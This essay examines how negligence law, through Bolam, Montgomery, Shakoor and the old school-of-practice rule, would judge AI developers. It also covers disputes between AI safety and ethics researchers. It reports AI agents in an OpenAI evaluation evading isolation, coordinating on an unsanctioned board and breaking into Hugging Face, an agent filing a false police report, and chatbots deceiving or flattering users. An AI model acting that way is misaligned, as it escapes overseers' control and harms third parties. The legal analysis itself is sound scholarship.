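AI companies will find it hard to argue that nobody could have imagined a disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects statements by their leaders. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A claimant would quote these statements,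 but they are about superintelligence and the fate of civilisation. They don't prove that either man foresaw a smaller harm, such as an AI customer-service agent emptying someone's bank account.

The law asks what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so a chief executive can't make a danger unforeseeable by ignoring it. This only partly avoids the apparent unfairness of leaving a company worse off because its chief executive was candid, since proof that the defendant actually knew about a risk always helps the claimant.

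### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another were communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A state's lawsuit need not follow the rules of negligence, and Pennsylvania's decisions don't bind Californian judges. But if someone who lost data in the attack brought a negligence claim in a court that followed *Levine*, the judge would have to separate two complaints.

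One would be that OpenAI's staff missed the warning signs. The court would want to know what the logs contained, who saw them and when. If everyone agreed that unauthorised messages between isolated agents call for stopping the evaluation, OpenAI could not call experts in its defence who thought such messages harmless, any more than Dr Rosen could have called doctors who ignored inverted nipples. It could argue that the messages were hard to find or interpret, and the jury would have to decide whether a careful operator would have understood them.

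The other complaint would be that the isolation was too weak. OpenAI might have a defence if it could prove that a considerable number of respected professionals ran this kind of evaluation with the same design. Some might cut the agents off from the internet completely, for example, while others allowed a few monitored connections to make the hacking test more realistic. The choice would depend partly on how likely people thought an escape was, much as the choice between yearly and regular mammograms probably depended on how likely people thought a cancer was. If both designs were in common use by July 2026, the jury would not have to decide whose estimate was better. It would have to decide that if OpenAI had simply judged an escape unlikely and used weaker isolation to save effort.

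OpenAI has since stopped giving its most capable models live internet access during training. California's rules of evidence generally don't allow a claimant to present that change as an admission, because a company might hesitate to fix a danger if the fix could be used to prove its negligence. The claimant would instead need witnesses to testify about what careful developers did before July.

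## What if the camps disagree about which harms matter?

Two experts could agree on the probability of every kind of AI disaster and still argue about which ones a company should work on first. Much of the quarrel between AI ethics scholars and catastrophic-risk researchers is of this kind. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites a 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about existential risk. Hinton said his concerns "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Many ethics scholars complain that fear of extinction draws attention away from people AI systems are already hurting.

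The schools-of-thought rules don't help much here. A negligence case is about an injury to a particular claimant, and nobody in court has to rank that injury against other possible harms.

### The argument that extinction is a distraction

The best-known version of the argument is in a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, 2023). The same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender published "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype" in *Scientific American*. Critics quoted by the *Washington Post* thought that people worried about extinction were obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

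Others object on behalf of poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes the fear of extinction as a preoccupation of wealthy people in the global North, who are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also reports the milder view of a House of Lords committee, which thought apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers, but would not rule out a catastrophe.

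One reply is that people can worry about both sets of harms. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asks why we shouldn't care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument step by step. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the worry, and more investment doesn't have to mean less attention to harm. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves, but it is less clear that they owe their prominence to talk of extinction.

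### What headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

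Each experiment had four main groups. Three read five headlines with opening lines, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Across the three experiments, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

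The headlines about existential risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. In the third experiment, all four groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One result did support the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. So a few headlines probably don't distract ordinary readers from immediate harms.

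But the distraction argument is also about institutions. A member of the public can raise one rating without lowering another, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them among competing problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, draws the same distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

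### Can everyday harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the two camps may be worrying about different routes to the same disaster. Most writing on existential risk assumes what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a sudden event, usually caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or cripples humanity for good. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes a permanent collapse.

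She illustrates this with a scenario in which deepfakes and propaganda have destroyed public trust, surveillance has frightened people out of speaking freely, and automated trading has made markets fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms would have threatened humanity by itself, and ethics scholars already study most of them.

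*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that today's AI systems could worsen other threats to humanity even if no one builds a misaligned superintelligence.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. Covid is good evidence that crises spread, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. She leaves the probability of such a collapse for separate study.

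If Kasirzadeh is right, an auditor who stops a company from releasing a manipulative chatbot also does a little to prevent a catastrophe. The camps would still have to decide where to put their effort, because the two routes call for different defences. For the decisive route, she recommends central control of advanced AI, along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation. For the accumulative one, she wants many specialised bodies to monitor their own sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system.

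Her theory would help few claimants, because an accumulative catastrophe has many causes. A court could hardly blame the developer of one chatbot for the collapse of public trust.

### Negligence does not rank harms

Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself, and his parents sue the developer. A respected catastrophic-risk researcher testifies for the developer that any sensible company puts preventing bioweapons first. That may well be true, but the parents complain that the chatbot should have ended the conversation and directed their son to a crisis line. The court has to compare the burden of that precaution with the injury it might have prevented. The danger from bioweapons is irrelevant unless preventing them competes with that precaution. The researcher could even agree that leaving out the crisis line was careless.

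An ethics scholar who ranks discrimination above runaway agents would be just as little help to a company with a leaky sandbox.

Some of the harms that ethics scholars stress rarely lead to negligence claims. English negligence law mainly compensates people for physical injury, psychiatric illness and damaged property. It covers purely financial loss only in limited circumstances, and humiliation alone hardly ever. A woman rejected by a biased hiring tool would do better to sue the employer under the Equality Act 2010, and if someone misused her data she would use data protection law. These statutes have their own tests. If a hiring tool puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer generally has to show that using it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. An employment tribunal decides whether it is, and the employer can't win just by showing that a responsible body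 of recruiters uses the same tool.

American officials also rely on other laws. A February 2025 analysis by the National Association of Attorneys General identified consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection laws as the states' main tools against AI companies, according to theinnovationattorney in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

A negligence claim can't address extinction, because the claimant must already have suffered an injury and extinction would leave nobody to sue. Anyone who wants a court to help prevent extinction has to go to court beforehand, usually with a different kind of claim. In September 2026, Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI developing what the state called a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" without guardrails approved by a third party (Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*,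 2026).

In November, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. In one, an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a Californian statute and seeks court orders. The groups could sue together without agreeing on which harm matters most. They include Public Citizen, which campaigns for consumers; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI.

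### Montgomery: when a professional's judgement is about values

Even if a court did have to consider a developer's priorities, it might not defer to the developer's peers on them. The UK Supreme Court has held that the Bolam test is unsuitable for some questions that depend on values.

*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a diabetic woman who gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and there was a 9 to 10 per cent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not mention this risk because she thought that women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean section, and that caesareans were not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and a lack of oxygen badly injured him. The Scottish courts applied a version of the Bolam test and rejected the mother's claim, but the Supreme Court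 allowed her appeal.

Lord Kerr and Lord Reed accepted that doctors are the experts on what might go wrong. But the patient decides which of those risks to take, and her reasons may have nothing to do with medicine. If Bolam governed what doctors must tell patients, it would protect differences that came from doctors' attitudes to their patients rather than from "divergent schools of thought in medical science". Lady Hale suspected Dr McLellan of thinking that vaginal delivery was "in some way morally preferable". She said the Bolam test "becomes quite inapposite" once an argument involves "value judgments of this sort".

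The camps' priorities depend heavily on value judgements. Ranking extinction against discrimination requires deciding how much future people count, and whether a small chance of an enormous loss matters more than a smaller loss happening now. A machine-learning expert may know a lot about how likely each harm is, but has no special authority on those judgements.

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Webster (A Child) v Burton Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2017) shows how much difference *Montgomery* can make. As 12KBW recount, a scan in November 2002 should have alerted doctors that a baby was small and that his head and abdomen were out of proportion. There was also too much fluid around him. A small amount of recent research, based on very few cases, linked this combination to a higher risk of death around birth. The trial judge found that a respectable body of doctors would not have changed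 their plans because of such incomplete research, so the hospital won on that point.

The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. The consultant should have told the mother about the research, however incomplete, and left the choice to her. She had trained as a nurse and would have asked the hospital to induce labour around her due date, 27 December. Her son was born on 7 January with a brain injury he had suffered two or three days earlier.

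The evidence in *Webster* was thin, and a respectable body of doctors would not have acted on it. If the rule from that case applied to AI, a developer might have to tell users about early research suggesting that its chatbot harmed some of them, even if many of its peers saw no reason to change the product.

### Can the rule protect strangers?

*Montgomery* was about a patient who could have discussed her options with her doctor and chosen a different treatment. A chatbot's user is in a roughly similar position, since the developer can give a warning and the user can stop using the product. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed mentioned the labels on medicines as one reason why patients can now make their own decisions. But a developer can't usefully warn a hospital whose database one of its agents might break into next month, because the hospital isn't being offered anything it could refuse.

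On a narrow reading, therefore, *Montgomery* does not protect strangers. It requires doctors to inform patients before they consent, and nobody asks strangers for their consent.

Its reasoning could extend beyond the duty it created. If professional skill does not entitle a doctor to decide which risks a patient should accept, it is hard to see why that skill should entitle a developer to decide which risks a stranger must accept. The stranger has even less say than the patient and may get no benefit from the system. A court that accepted this argument would refuse to apply the Bolam test and would itself weigh the stranger's safety against the developer's interests, as it does for most defendants. It would not require developers to consult everyone they might injure.

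That would go well beyond what the judges in *Montgomery* decided. A developer's barrister would point out that *Bolam* still governs the choice of treatment, which also involves weighing one harm against another.

### McCulloch: what stays with the professionals

The UK Supreme Court supported that barrister's side of the argument in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch went into hospital twice with chest pains and died of a cardiac arrest the day after his second discharge. His cardiologist had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs, a possible treatment for inflammation around the heart. She did not think they were appropriate because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis. A responsible body of doctors agreed with her. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs anyway and let him choose.

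The court rejected this. Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows imagined a patient with ten possible treatments, each of which some responsible body of doctors would regard as reasonable. If the patient's own doctor thinks only four are reasonable, and a responsible body agrees, the doctor must discuss those four but may leave out the other six, even if the doctor knows that other responsible doctors would offer them. The judges did not want to make doctors present treatments they thought unsuitable, or overwhelm patients with information.

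*Disappointingly clinical*, an academic comment on the case, calls the decision inconsistent with *Montgomery*. The worry is understandable, because a doctor who disapproves of a treatment could leave it off the list. The judges answered that Dr McLellan could not have done this, since no responsible body of doctors denied that a caesarean was a reasonable alternative.

By analogy, a court might let engineers reject six of ten ways to make a chatbot safer for suicidal users if respected colleagues agreed. Whether those users deserve protection at all would be a different sort of question.

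### The case for leaving priorities to developers

Developers could reply that they have to set priorities to build any safeguards. A safety team has a limited number of engineers and limited time before a release. If it spends a week testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, it has one week less to test how the model talks to people in distress. Emergency doctors also decide whom to treat first, and we still regard that as medicine. It takes expertise to know which tests are most likely to find a serious flaw in the time available, and *McCulloch* suggests that judges will respect expert judgement when professionals narrow their options.

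Some safeguards also conflict with each other. Suppose a company stores and scans its users' conversations to catch anyone planning a biological attack. A catastrophic-risk researcher may consider this essential, while an ethics scholar may call it mass surveillance. The company can't satisfy both, and either choice would have respectable support. The dispute over restraints in Bolam's case was fairly similar, except that John Bolam would have borne the risk either way. The company would be giving up its users' privacy to protect other people, so its decision looks less technical.

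The argument from limited budgets is weaker, because companies set their own budgets. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed observed in *Montgomery* that medical care now depends partly on decisions about resources and costs made by people outside the medical professions, and they described these decisions as institutional responsibilities. A technology company's safety budget seems to be the same kind of decision. If the board pays for ten engineers when the work needs thirty, the company may be careless even if the ten divide their time sensibly. A responsible body of engineers could accept how the team used its time without accepting that it was so understaffed.

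### The October 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, partly over its spending on safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states accuse the company of creating a false appearance of safety, partly through an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately, but they share lawyers, and much of the text in their complaints is the same.

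The states mainly claim that OpenAI misled consumers about how safe its products were. They rely mostly on consumer protection law, so the schools-of-thought rules don't directly apply. Florida had sued in June, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that Florida's suit treated ChatGPT as a defective product. But the October suits cover harms that concern both camps, and the same facts could lead to negligence claims. For each main allegation, the table suggests whose knowledge would help a court.

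| Allegation | Whose knowledge bears on it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT encouraged delusions, or encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence | Psychiatrists and psychologists, and AI ethics scholars who study harm to users |
| ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice | Doctors, and people who test models for accuracy |
| ChatGPT flattered users and imitated human emotion to make them dependent | AI ethics scholars, and safety researchers who study how training produces flattery |
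| OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent | Privacy specialists, including some AI ethics scholars |
| AI agents hacked other companies and deceived people | Catastrophic-risk researchers and computer-security engineers |
| OpenAI tested its products too little and exaggerated their safety | OpenAI's own staff and records, and auditors from either camp |

Several of the best witnesses belong to neither camp. A psychiatrist can explain what a chatbot should not say to a suicidal teenager without having an opinion on superintelligence. Flattery concerns both camps, since a model that tells people what they want to hear can harm a lonely user now and might also hide its mistakes from the people supervising it.

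The states raise catastrophe more directly in a few places. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states' demands would restrict self-improving models unless someone can show that they are aligned with human values. Catastrophic-risk researchers would be obvious witnesses for the states here, and risk optimists for OpenAI, but they would mostly argue about how large the danger is.

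OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and keeps improving them. Fortune notes that all the allegations may predate August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

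## Are the camps parts of one field or separate fields?

Suppose an app that checks moles for cancer misses a melanoma because its developer trained it mostly on photographs of pale skin. The patient sues, and the developer calls a catastrophic-risk researcher, who testifies that checking the app's overall accuracy was enough. The patient's barrister will probably object that this witness has never tested anything for bias.

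If the camps belong to one field, a witness from another camp who approves of the defendant's bias testing is a colleague with a different opinion, and the people who share that opinion might be a responsible body. If bias testing is a field of its own, that witness is an outsider whose approval carries little weight, as a dentist's would in a case about heart surgery. The case law refers to the defendant's own field. McNair's direction in Bolam's case referred to people skilled in "that particular art", and in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* Lord Scarman asked whether a specialist had shown the ordinary skill of a doctor "in the appropriate speciality".

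English courts also limit what outsiders can prove against a defendant. In *Sansom v Metcalfe Hambleton* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a judge could not find a surveyor negligent on a structural engineer's evidence alone, because the surveyor had not claimed an engineer's skill. A herbalist later relied on the case (Fordham 2001, *The Standard of Care Applicable to Practitioners of Alternative Medicine*). An old American rule went further and judged members of a separate school only by that school's own tenets. A developer would therefore want courts to treat its supporters as members of its field and its critics as outsiders.

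### Who writes papers with whom

The best measurement of the distance between two of the camps is a December 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller. They collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, most of which focus on machine learning or language processing. They drew up lists of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They kept the 6,442 papers that matched at least one keyword and that a language model classified as mainly about safety or ethics.

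Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as safety if it matched only safety keywords, as ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and as mixed if it matched both. Fewer than a tenth of the papers were mixed. They classified authors in the same way, by adding up the scores of each author's papers.

Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between members of the same community. For two communities of similar size, the figure would be about 50 per cent if people chose co-authors regardless of community. The links between the communities also seemed fragile, since about 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of them.

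A barrister could use these figures to argue that safety and ethics are separate fields, but they are weaker evidence for that than they seem. Roytburg and Miller counted 51 per cent of the repeat authors as mixed, meaning they had written something that touched both subjects. Another 27 per cent were pure safety authors and 22 per cent were pure ethics authors. Some of the mixed authors may have used a word from the other list only by chance, which is more likely for people who write more papers.

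The 83.1 per cent figure does not show these mixed authors. It is exactly consistent with the separate rates for safety (73.5 per cent) and ethics (68.2 per cent) if the calculation puts every author it counts into one of two groups. A pure safety author can never have written a paper with a pure ethics author, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. So every link between the two communities must involve a mixed author whom the calculation assigned to one side. The method itself creates some of the separation it finds, because it labels co-authors partly on the basis of papers they share.

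The fragile links are mostly a feature of academic networks in general. In Roytburg and Miller's detailed results, 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities run through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors, but the figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. Chains of five or fewer collaborations connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics author pairs, below the 21.5 per cent expected by chance. But such chains connected only 15 per cent of pairs within ethics, so a random ethics author was slightly more likely to be linked to a safety author than to another ethics author.

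The keywords are also unreliable. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the safety list picked up 41 per cent of the papers it should have left out, and the ethics list picked up 56 per cent. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but the rest were still assigned to a community by keyword. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two papers about why a model rejected a loan could be placed in different communities because of a choice of word.

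The study has no category for risk optimists. Optimism is an opinion about danger, which can't be identified from keywords. An optimist who studied reward hacking would count as a safety researcher, and one who studied biased data would count as an ethics researcher. The study also leaves out preprints and company reports, where catastrophic-risk researchers publish much of their work.

Judges have never required members of a profession to write papers together. Psychiatrists who restrained their patients and those who didn't all belonged to the same profession, regardless of whom they published with.

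### The case for a single field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that AI safety is much broader than concern about extinction. They searched two large indexes of academic research in November 2023, followed citations from eleven influential papers, and sorted the resulting 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning data that is messy or unlike what the system has seen before. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and included papers on agents that resist correction and the few papers on superintelligence.

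Most of this work resembles ordinary safety engineering. Making a classifier work reliably on bad data is roughly what reliability engineers do for aircraft, and defending it against attack is computer security. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that someone can work on AI safety without believing in existential risk. On that view, LeCun, who compares making AI safe to building a jet, is in the same field as Bengio.

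The review is less helpful about AI ethics scholars. It searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", but not for terms related to bias, fairness or discrimination. It found some work on privacy and accountability, but it can't show how much of AI ethics belongs to the same field. "Robust" is also a common word in statistics, which may partly explain why noisy data ranked first. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where catastrophic-risk researchers conduct much of their debate.

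People from all three camps sometimes work together. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 lists Bengio, Hinton, Raji, Narayanan and Kapoor among its contributors, although Roytburg and Miller complain that it largely neglected bias and fairness. The reviewers thanked in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include Lifland and Roel Dobbe, who has written with Raji about AI safety. This is slight evidence that the camps form one field, since a surgeon and an architect could both review a report on hospital safety.

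Comparing AI safety to engineering could hurt a developer. In *Rossell v. Volkswagen of America* (1985), the Supreme Court of Arizona explained that doctors, unlike car engineers, can set their own standard of care because they are trusted to put the public's protection ahead of profit. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, cites the case and doubts that this contrast still holds, because medicine is now big business too. But he concludes that doctors should lose that privilege, and he does not propose giving it to engineers. If AI safety is a branch of engineering, the camps may well form one field, but American courts have usually not let that field set its own standard.

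### When doctors belonged to rival schools

American judges faced separate fields in the nineteenth century, when several kinds of doctor competed for patients. Orthodox doctors, or allopaths, often used strong and unpleasant drugs. Homeopaths gave tiny doses of substances that produce the same symptoms as the disease. Others relied on water or herbs. Under the school-of-practice rule, a court judged a doctor's treatment by the doctrines of his own school "and not by those of other schools". The quotation is from *Spead v. Tomlinson* (1904), which attributes it to *Patten v. Wiggin*, an 1862 decision of the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine.

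One reason for the rule was that the schools wanted to put each other out of business. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Schools of Practice* explains that allopaths were happy to call homeopaths incompetent. State legislatures had not chosen between the schools, so judges were reluctant to let anyone use a lawsuit to attack an approved one. LeCun's attacks on his competitors resemble the attacks these schools made on each other.

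The rule gave practitioners a reason to found their own schools. In *Nelson v. Harrington* (1888), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, a boy's father had hired a "clairvoyant physician", who went into a trance, diagnosed the boy and prescribed a remedy. He did not examine the boy or claim to have studied medicine. The treatment went badly, and the boy sued. The defendant wanted the judge to tell the jury that he was not liable if he had followed the clairvoyant system with the ordinary skill of clairvoyants.

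The court refused to treat clairvoyants as a school of medicine. A school must have "rules and principles of practice" that guide all its members, so that any two competent members would treat a given case in much the same way. Clairvoyants shared a method of diagnosis but not of treatment, so two of them could go into the same kind of trance and prescribe opposite treatments. The defendant therefore had to show the skill of ordinary doctors in good standing nearby, and he lost.

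The AI camps would have trouble qualifying as schools under *Nelson*. Bengio and Yudkowsky fear the same disaster but would not recommend the same response, and LeCun and Andreessen are no closer to agreeing on one. A smaller group with an agreed procedure, such as bias auditors or people who test models for hacking ability, has a better chance of counting as a school than any of the three camps. Bias auditors probably come closest to the Wisconsin court's definition, because two competent auditors might run similar checks on the same hiring tool.

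### Training and licences

The school-of-practice rule faded as medical training converged. Osteopaths, who originally emphasised the muscles and skeleton, had long had their own standard of care. Raftery (1984), in *Implications of Medical Education of Osteopaths and Allopaths*, argued that their education had become so similar to that of other doctors that courts should hold both groups to the same standard. Osteopaths would then lose the protection of a separate and perhaps lower standard. But Raftery pointed out that the United States had more than 21,000 osteopaths, easily enough to count as a respectable minority within a single medical profession. Where they still treated a condition differently from other doctors, they could defend the treatment on that basis.

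A 1923 ruling in one state required a chiropractor who examined a patient before treatment to show the care usual in a recognised school of medicine. The state's supreme court overruled it in 1988, in the case of a patient who said his chiropractor should have sent him to a doctor. According to Science-Based Medicine's *CAM and the Law Part 3*, the court reasoned that chiropractors had no separate licence in 1923, but by 1988 the law had defined and limited what they could do.

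AI developers aren't licensed, so no legislature has drawn a boundary between the camps. Most of the well-known optimists and catastrophic-risk researchers appear to belong to one field by training, as LeCun and Bengio's shared Turing Award suggests. The ethics scholars are more mixed. Gebru is a computer scientist, but others come from linguistics, law or sociology. On Raftery's reasoning, Gebru could testify, as a member of the developer's own field, about how a careful developer documents its data. A sociologist could explain whom the system harmed, but might not be able to say how a competent engineer would have built it.

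### Shakoor v Situ: the herbalist and *The Lancet*

England's High Court had to choose between two kinds of medicine in *Shakoor v Situ*, reported in 2001. According to Fordham, Kang Situ trained for five years in China in both traditional and modern medicine and practised as a doctor in Beijing. He moved to Britain in 1988 and began practising Chinese herbal medicine there in 1993. He was not qualified as a doctor in Britain, but he belonged to a voluntary register of herbalists that set exams and had a code of ethics.

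Abdul Shakoor, aged 32, had several harmless fatty lumps under his skin. The only Western treatment was surgery. In November 1994 he went to Situ, who gave him ten sachets of herbs to boil and drink, one every two days. After nine doses he became very ill. His liver failed, and he died in January 1995, three days after a transplant. The experts agreed that the herbs had probably caused it. None of the ingredients was poisonous, but Shakoor had suffered a rare reaction that nobody could have predicted.

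His widow argued that Situ should not have prescribed the herbs, or should at least have warned her husband. *The Lancet* and other medical journals had carried letters and papers linking such remedies to liver damage, and Situ had read none of them. He replied that his Chinese textbooks and periodicals called the remedy completely safe. His barrister cited the surveyor's case and pointed out that no herbalist had testified against Situ.

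The judge, Bernard Livesey QC, found no earlier case on the point anywhere in the common-law world. He did not want the followers of any alternative therapy to dictate the standard by which he judged them. But he also thought it unfair to hold a herbalist to the standard of orthodox doctors, since the herbalist had never claimed to be one and the patient had chosen not to see one.

So he took a middle course. A court should start with the practitioner's own art, but must also consider that the practitioner works "alongside orthodox medicine". The remedy has to be safe, and tradition is not enough to prove that it is. Patients who react badly will probably go to an orthodox hospital, whose doctors may write about them in orthodox journals. The herbalist must therefore take steps to find out what those journals report, but can do so by subscribing to an association that searches them.

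The widow still lost. She had not called an expert to show that Situ had fallen below the standard of his art. She could also have won by proving that the art's usual standard in Britain was too low, given the known risks. But Livesey thought a careful general practitioner could, without being negligent, have missed the letters or have read them and still prescribed the herbs. The risk of liver damage was lower than with many modern medicines. Fordham thinks Situ was rather lucky, and that other herbalists would be unwise to stay as ignorant as he was.

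AI has no licensed orthodoxy for a developer to practise alongside, but Livesey's point about hospitals would apply quite well. Harm to people from an AI system tends to be reported in somebody else's publications, such as an ethics scholar's study of chatbot users or a security group's report on an escaped agent. A developer that read only research on making models more capable would be in the same position as Situ with his Chinese textbooks. It could follow the risk optimists' methods, but a court that adopted *Shakoor* would also ask what the other camps had published about the danger.

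This duty has limits. If a general practitioner can miss a letter in *The Lancet* without breaching it, a developer can presumably miss a post on the AI Alignment Forum. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which was news around the world, would be much harder to miss. Livesey also asked whether the published warnings would have changed what a careful practitioner did. A paper that warned of superintelligence in general terms might not have led anyone to build a better sandbox.

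### People who never chose a school

Livesey asked why a patient who had rejected orthodox doctors should later complain that he didn't get their standard of care. *Spead v. Tomlinson* includes an old example of the same reasoning. If a man with a bad eye hires a farrier, who treats him as he would a horse, and the man goes blind, he has no legal ground for complaint because he knew he was going to a farrier.

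In *Nelson*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court gave the patient's choice less weight. The boy's father knew about the trances, but the court said this didn't matter because it wanted to protect credulous people as well as careful ones. People also often choose a practitioner without choosing the theory behind the treatment. The father testified that he "did not depend on the trance business" and thought the man was a good doctor.

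This is even more true of AI. Someone who uses a chatbot has probably picked it because it is good, cheap or already on their phone. A homeopath's patient at least knows which school the homeopath follows, but a chatbot's user can't see on the screen whether its makers agree with LeCun or Bengio. A company that buys Anthropic's models because it likes Anthropic's views on safety has made something closer to a real choice, but its own customers haven't.

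Strangers have not chosen a developer's school. It would be absurd to tell the people whose data was on Hugging Face that they must accept the standards of whichever school OpenAI belongs to. So the argument from choice gives a developer no good reason to ask to be judged only by its own camp's tenets, except perhaps against a customer who knew about those tenets and wanted them.

The Bolam test does not depend on choice in the same way. The women whose smear tests went wrong in *Penney* had presumably never heard of their screeners, and the Court of Appeal still used Bolam to decide whether the screeners had been careless. The test rests on the idea that competent people in one field can reasonably disagree. A developer that injures a stranger should therefore argue that the camps are parts of one field. But critics from the other camps would then belong to the field too, and could testify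 against the developer.

### Eleven surgeons out of a thousand

Once a court has settled on a field, it must decide whose opinions within it count. The Court of Appeal's *De Freitas v O'Brien and Connolly* (1995) shows how much this can matter. After an operation on her spine, Mrs De Freitas had severe pain of a different kind. Her surgeon suspected that something was pressing on a nerve root and operated again to find out. According to Casemine's *De Freitas v. O'Brien*, a summary of the appeal, she did not have the usual shooting pain or any other clear sign of a trapped nerve, and her scan showed nothing. She later suffered complications and sued.

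The patient's side argued that nobody should explore a spine on such thin evidence. The surgeon's experts, who specialised in spinal surgery, thought the second operation was necessary to confirm or rule out a trapped nerve. She replied that they were a very small and unrepresentative group. Anthony Perera, an orthopaedic surgeon in Cardiff, writes that the court accepted as few as eleven surgeons out of a possible thousand.

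She lost at trial and again on appeal. The Court of Appeal held that a responsible body need not be large, as long as its members are respected and expert. The trial judge found that the surgeon had falsified his notes of the operation, but that did not make the decision to operate negligent.

Eleven in a thousand is about 1 per cent, but the thousand surgeons practised generally in the wider specialities, while the eleven concentrated on spines. If spinal surgery is a speciality with its own standards, the same eleven may be a large part of it, even if nobody's opinion about the operation changes.

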